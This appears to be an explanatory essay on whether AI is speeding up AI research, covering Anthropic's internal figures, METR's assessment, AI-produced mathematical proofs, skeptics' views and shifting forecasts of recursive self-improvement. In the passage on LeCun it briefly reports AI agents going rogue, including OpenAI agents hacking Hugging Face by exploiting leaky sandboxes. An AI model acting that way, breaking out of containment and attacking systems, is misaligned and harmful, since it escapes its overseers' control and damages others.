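Anthropic had published its own figures in June, in *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for relying on an earlier staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

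Experiments provide more informative figures. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks it to make the program faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times. The figure of 52 depends on how slow the original program was, so we can infer little from it about real training runs, but the comparison between models is fair.

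In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

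Anthropic also tested models' judgment at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down a wrong path. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This second figure, given in a footnote, is the better guide to whether Claude could replace a good researcher.

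### METR's assessment

Anthropic made these measurements of itself. METR then spent eleven weeks examining the company, from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data and took no payment.

Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes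 its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

From this and other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the acceleration.

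Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

Some evidence suggests that the hidden material doesn't point to a slower pace. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in the private version of that document that the speedup had plausibly exceeded 2, and one of its indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.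 Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so people who see only released models would notice less acceleration.

### Why both findings can be true

| | Shadow evaluations | METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published August 2026 | August to October 2026 |
| Models | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |
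| Work measured | Answering an open-ended question | Raising scores on well-specified tasks |
| Role of people | Technical help and a request for clearer writing | Choosing directions and judging results |
| Result | Two rejected papers | About twice the earlier rate of progress |

Newer models might do better on the shadow evaluations, but the difference in models probably isn't the main explanation, because METR, which has no stake in the skeptics' position, found the same weakness three months later. METR measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete, and that length had been doubling about every four months. Its capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains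 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The kind of work matters more. Claude agents also proposed their own hypotheses in Anthropic's experiment on supervision, and they far outperformed two human researchers. They had a score to raise, unlike the TabPFN agent, which gave up on all its ideas in fourteen hours.

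Human involvement explains most of the rest. The agents in the shadow evaluations were good at engineering but poor at deciding what to do next. A researcher who makes those decisions and leaves the engineering to Claude would be much faster, even though Claude alone would fail. Kirgis and colleagues' results are therefore what one would expect at a company where AI speeds up research but doesn't run it.

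METR's figure, however, measures progress mainly by scores on well-specified tasks, which are also the tasks at which AI improves fastest. If judgment is improving more slowly, Anthropic could be raising benchmark scores twice as fast as before while approaching autonomous AI research at less than twice the old rate.

### How much faster are the researchers?

A doubling of overall progress implies a larger speedup of the researchers. Cotra (2026) works through this inference step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

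Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double, since (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. Cotra estimates this speedup in methods at 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Kokotajlo and his co-authors called the same speedup the progress multiplier, and in their scenario it reached 3 only in January 2027.

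Better methods in turn require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of progress in methods is proportional to

√(labor × compute)

With compute unchanged, doubling the rate takes 4 times as much labor, and tripling it takes 9 times as much. Cotra then adjusts upward because the easiest ideas are found first, and arrives at about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12-fold.

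The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure of 10 assumes that compute matters as much as labor. If compute mattered less, a smaller gain in labor would explain the same doubling. The only separate evidence is the staff's own estimates, and METR has warned about relying on estimates of this kind. If 10 is roughly right, it supports both camps, because AI has made researchers about ten times as productive but the company's models are improving only twice as fast.

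### Is judgment the bottleneck?

Narayanan and Kapoor's side could say that AI is accelerating the easy part of research, and that the need for human judgment will soon limit the overall pace. If people must still do 5% of the original work, AI can speed up the whole by at most 20 times. Anthropic estimates that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. On that estimate, AI's poor judgment would keep it from working alone, but researchers could still work much faster with it than they do now.

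The estimate may be too low. In the shadow evaluations, people had already set the direction, but the agents still failed because they dropped ideas too early and trusted weak results. Someone has to catch such mistakes throughout a project. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue.

Kirgis and colleagues allow that AI companies might be able to automate their progress without the open-ended skills they measured. But they see good reasons to think that the difference between verifiable and open-ended work matters for speeding up AI research, partly because Anthropic itself cites Claude's rising success on open-ended coding tasks as evidence of self-improvement. They don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on raising well-defined scores. Anthropic argues that it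 is mostly the latter, because ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and in between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. That is a fair description of much recent progress, but the supervision method that did so well in a small experiment failed to transfer cleanly, which is a reason to be cautious about trusting good scores.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the question of when AI will automate AI research from the question of whether acceleration would feed on itself. Davidson sees strong evidence that automation is closer than expected, but weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages.

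In the first stage, more capable models supply more research labor. Davidson thinks this effect is much stronger than expected, because about two years' worth of progress on the index brought a very large gain in labor. In the second stage, more labor has to produce more research, even if compute for experiments is scarce. Davidson's view of this stage changed only slightly. Progress doubled although training compute did not grow any faster, which counts against the view that extra labor is nearly useless without extra compute. Davidson finds it more plausible that compute will limit the speedup to several times today's pace, and the doubling does not count against this milder view. Some new methods may also work only in larger models, so researchers cannot find them until they have more compute. In the third stage, more research has to produce better models, and Davidson thinks this link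 is a bit stronger than it had seemed.

If Davidson is right, an AI with excellent research judgment could still spend most of its time waiting for chips. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion "could still go either way."

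## Late 2026: what the skeptics say now, and how forecasts have moved

While METR was examining Anthropic, AI systems began solving some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These solutions were the strongest evidence yet against the claim that language models cannot do original research.

### What the proofs achieved

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers produced by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. The model fully solved 63% of those 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. At least three of the results are of the kind that wins a Fields Medal. Only about a fifth are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching. The average result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly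 $100 to $1,000.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that someone at dinner the night before asked whether AI would need several more years to prove it. The organizations behind Lean and its main library of formal mathematics confirmed the proof the day after the announcement.

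Nobody had written these proofs down before, so the models could not have copied them, and by any ordinary standard the work is original. But part of the researcher's job is already done when the problem is a stated conjecture. The question is fixed, it is clear what would count as an answer, and mathematicians have agreed for years that the answer matters. A proof checker also makes it easy to detect and discard failed proofs, so OpenAI's project was a great success even though it published nothing on nine out of ten of the problems it tried. The agent that worked on the TabPFN alarm in the shadow evaluations had no such checker, so it had to judge for itself whether its failed ideas meant anything, which it did badly.

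The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), drew a more alarming conclusion. He argues that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He also points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign long before any AI could attempt it. This is his answer to the doubt that the model in the October results, which solved 372 of 4,000 problems, may only have found the ones that happened to suit it. His argument about testable work is strong for the parts of AI research that have a score, such as training speed, but much weaker for deciding which score is worth raising.

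Some philosophers and mathematicians object that the Riemann proof teaches nobody anything. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight. This one would run to about 60,000 pages in ordinary notation. Alpöge first said more than 250,000 but later admitted that was a joke, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The objection matters more in mathematics than in AI research, where a faster training method saves money even if nobody knows why it works. Still, understanding one result often leads to the next. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson expects that mathematicians who grasped the ideas in OpenAI's papers could do all sorts of new things with them.

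### Narayanan's "unless and until"

In July 2026, Narayanan gave a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. In the annotated version, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says that the "normal technology" framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. He thinks people should take that possibility seriously, but he is "not particularly losing sleep over it". He also says, "We're not AI skeptics", though that label is common in this debate.

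He concedes that AI's abilities in software engineering and AI research are advancing very rapidly. He still firmly maintains that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. His treatment of recursive self-improvement has changed. The 2025 essay argued that a gradual increase in automation was more likely than a sudden break. In the keynote, he treats a sudden break as a case in which the framework may no longer apply.

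Critics could say that this condition has turned "normal technology" into a truism. If AI is normal until something abnormal happens, no sharp break could prove the framework wrong, because the break would count as the exception. Narayanan's best reply is that the framework is a causal model of how AI's abilities affect the economy, "not a slogan," and so it can be wrong. His claim about jobs makes no exception for recursive self-improvement, so it would be wrong if an AI company automated its research and mass layoffs followed across the economy within months.

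The reply works for the economy but doesn't help much with AI research, where the framework now gives little guidance about the event in dispute. The shadow evaluations, which Narayanan and his colleagues published a month after the keynote, are better evidence for his side on that question. His October interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), takes its title from a distinction in the 2025 essay, but that distinction has no bearing on how soon a company could build a very intelligent AI.

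### LeCun on predictable sequences

LeCun also spoke in Seoul on 12 October. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korea Herald story, he said that language models do very well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, but that most information about the real world is far harder to predict. He pointed out that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without training for it, or a car that can drive itself anywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. He therefore still expects the next breakthrough to come from world models.

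This is a real concession, since his 2023 slides listed mathematics among the things language models were not good at. His remaining claim is about the physical world, and it bears much less on AI research, which is largely code and mathematics. AI companies need the physical world for chips and electricity, but that limits how many experiments they can run more than how well an AI can design them.

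"Predictable" also seems the wrong word for a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) better explains why models improved so much at code and mathematics. Reasoning training rewards correct answers, and a program can check answers in both fields. If LeCun's claim were restated in this way, it would matter to AI research again. The boundary would fall within AI research, between work a program can check, such as improving training speed, and work it can't, such as choosing hypotheses, instead of between computers and the physical world.

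On safety, LeCun told Fortune in an October interview, which Constantin (2026) summarizes in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, that he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents went rogue, including the July hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He may be right about the sandboxes, but agents that can exploit such leaks are not weak at computer work.

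### Marcus on the proofs

Marcus first responded the day after OpenAI's October release, in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026). He wrote that the model might be a real step toward AGI, or it might be a clever use of Lean and synthetic data that would not work outside mathematics. He also complained that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about the system's design, its training or how often it failed. Later that week, figures from Leech and colleagues gave a rough idea of how often it failed. The broader complaint about disclosure is still valid, because only ten of the results came with the prompts OpenAI had used, and outsiders cannot tell how much help the model had with the other 362.

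Marcus was warmer about the Riemann proof, calling it "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). But he argued that current AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician who also knows AI well, had guided the work for months. He wrote that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed the mathematician.

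Marcus has conceded a good deal about what these systems can do. In 2020 he thought models like GPT-2 needed a fundamental rethink, and now he argues about how much human help a model needed to settle the best-known problem in mathematics. His point about guidance is evidence against autonomous AI research, but it counts little against faster AI research, because an AI company has many exceptional researchers who could guide Claude for months. The October results also took only three hours each, so they can't have involved months of guidance during the work itself.

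Marcus has added a concern about money to his older complaint about reliability. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop. He allows that reliability may be improving, but doubts that it will improve fast enough to justify the trillions that investors are putting in. His concern about spending could matter for recursive self-improvement even if he is wrong about the technology, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments if investors stopped paying for larger computing clusters.

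### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by that date. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even at those odds. The two men will agree on a panel of judges, who can count a task as feasible if it would take about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Ten completely separate systems, one for each task, would not qualify.

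In the first weeks of the bet, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. *2025 in AI predictions* records his prediction that no single system would manage more than four of the bet's ten tasks by the end of 2025. Three of the ten tasks relate to research.

**Writing code.** The AI must reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AIs often complete very large software projects when the results are easy to check. Frequent success falls short of reliable success, and code is harder to check against a client's vague description than against automatic tests.

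The bet requires the AI to **formalize published proofs**, turning them into a form that a program can verify. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that the startup Resolution did this for a major theorem about the resolution of singularities. The work took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000, well within the bet's limits, although a researcher had first worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan. The bet's proposed test is 20 papers from different areas, and the AI must succeed on all of them. An AI that succeeded on 95% of such papers would pass only about 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

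**Making discoveries.** The AI must make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with little or no human involvement. The Riemann proof probably fails this test because of Alpöge's role. Some of the October results are stronger candidates, but the judges would have to decide whether solving a problem someone else posed counts as such a discovery, and whether it shifted any paradigm.

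Even success on all three might not win the bet for Brundage. The list also includes Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays, and he loses if AI fails at more than two tasks. AI could take over AI research in 2027 and Marcus could still win because it writes mediocre books, writes mediocre screenplays and misses the jokes in films. The bet is therefore a poor test of the forecast in *AI 2027*, though it is a reasonable test of general intelligence, as both men intended.

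### How the AI 2027 forecasts moved

That forecast has moved in both directions since April 2025. In a note added that November, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. By the end of 2025, their forecasts had moved later still, and Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

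The slower dates fitted the early evidence. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. By July they had raised that to about 75%. The dates had already begun to move earlier again:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date given | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) | A new forecasting model |
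| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | Faster growth in the length of tasks AI could complete; the quality of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) | New estimates from coding speedups and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The rows cover different milestones, so they are not all directly comparable. The later milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, is reached when a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the best human researchers and no AI.

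*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change to two revisions by Kokotajlo. He shortened his estimate of the doubling time for AI's task length from 5.5 months to 4, and he decided that an automated coder would need to handle one-year tasks rather than three-year ones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports a small revision in August. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's subsequent assessment that AI had made overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. That speedup put reality five months ahead of the scenario. They now also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually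 all tasks before 2028. These forecasts all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

They were right to change their minds after such a surprise, but the new date is less secure than their agreement suggests. They say they could not reach strong conclusions about why their model was wrong, yet one of their methods uses the same model, restricted to the cases that match METR's estimate. This method gives the earliest median, February 2027. In the typical case, it assumes that AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, but the shadow evaluations published that August suggest otherwise. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and the latest date relies on AI company staff's estimates of their own productivity.

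Other forecasters changed their forecasts at the same time, as Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'*, but many of them were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement adds little evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Mowshowitz also thinks forecasters should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because the AI companies had been describing this pace all along. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) notes that most of the evidence still comes from those companies.

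### Naam on diminishing returns

In September, Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, made a detailed quantitative case that recursive self-improvement would fizzle out, which none of the four skeptics has done. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, and asks whether even full automation would lead to runaway progress. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that progress gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, so keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and researchers may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down.

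A simplified calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that every unit of improvement in AI helps produce r further units, which in turn produce r² more, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The total improvement grows without limit only when r reaches 1. A loop at a fifth of that strength (r = 0.2) turns one unit of improvement into 1.25, and a loop at a tenth (r = 0.1) turns it into 1.11. On numbers like Naam's, AI's contribution to its own improvement is useful but limited.

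Naam's argument, written six weeks before METR published its assessment, relied partly on there being no signs of acceleration. That claim now looks wrong, at least for Anthropic. The rest of his argument still stands, because one doubling of the pace does not show that another will follow. But r could change. Naam estimated it from data on AI systems that still depended on people to choose the experiments, and if AI learned to choose them well, the loop could become much stronger. Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.
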